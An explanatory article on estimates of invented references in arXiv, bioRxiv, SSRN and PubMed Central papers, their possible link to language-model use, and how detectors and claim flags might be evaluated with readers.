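| Collection | Estimated share invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references for 2025, assuming that the trends continued to December. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they examined a 10% sample of papers and apparently scaled up the result. Most affected papers had only a few unmatched references, so the problem isn't confined to a small number of wholly fabricated papers.

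Existing checks caught few of the invented references. About 79% of those in arXiv submissions passed moderation, and 85% of those in a set of bioRxiv preprints remained in the published journal versions. Neither process is designed to look up every reference, so these figures don't measure how well a dedicated detector would work.

The link to language models is indirect but plausible. The rise came after the models were widely adopted, and invented references were more common in fields and papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing. The study can't show whether models were getting better or worse, because the total also depends on how many authors use them and how carefully those authors check their references. In a laboratory test of ten models, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't ask for any, so the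 way people use a model also affects the number of invented references.

The count leaves out citations of real papers that don't support the claim, which Zhao and colleagues consider more common and harder to detect. They accepted a title if Google Scholar showed consistent citations to it, so their method could also miss an invented title that several papers have copied. They found that such titles are becoming more common, so this kind of lookup may become less reliable.

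The same approach could test a detector in real use. Suppose a group of journals starts checking references with one, and the share of invented references falls from 0.30% to 0.10%, while the share at similar journals that don't use it rises from 0.30% to 0.36%. The estimated effect is a reduction of 0.26 percentage points. Researchers would also need to read a sample of the cited works, in case authors had replaced invented references with real but irrelevant ones.

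### Whether flags help readers

Highlighting doubtful claims without changing them does not make a text more truthful, so any benefit depends on the reader. In a randomised experiment published in 2023, Spatharioti and colleagues at Microsoft had people compare products using an AI search tool that sometimes gave wrong information. Colour-coded highlighting of doubtful information made participants considerably more likely to notice the errors and improved their decisions. The tasks were short and people could check the answers, so the benefit may not carry over to a long medical or legal report.

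In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) studied 192 people and found that their trust in models depended on the situation, their experience and their knowledge of the subject. Hallucinations didn't make them distrust models altogether. The study didn't test flags, but it suggests that the same flag could affect an expert and a beginner differently.

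Suppose a text has 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false, and a detector flags 30 of the false claims and 48 true ones. A reader with time to check 78 claims would find about four errors by choosing claims at random and 30 by checking the flagged ones. A reader who would have checked every claim without the detector, but now trusts the unflagged ones, would find 30 errors instead of 50. A trial should therefore randomly assign readers to see flags or not, include errors that the detector misses and true claims that it flags, and record which claims the readers believe at the end.
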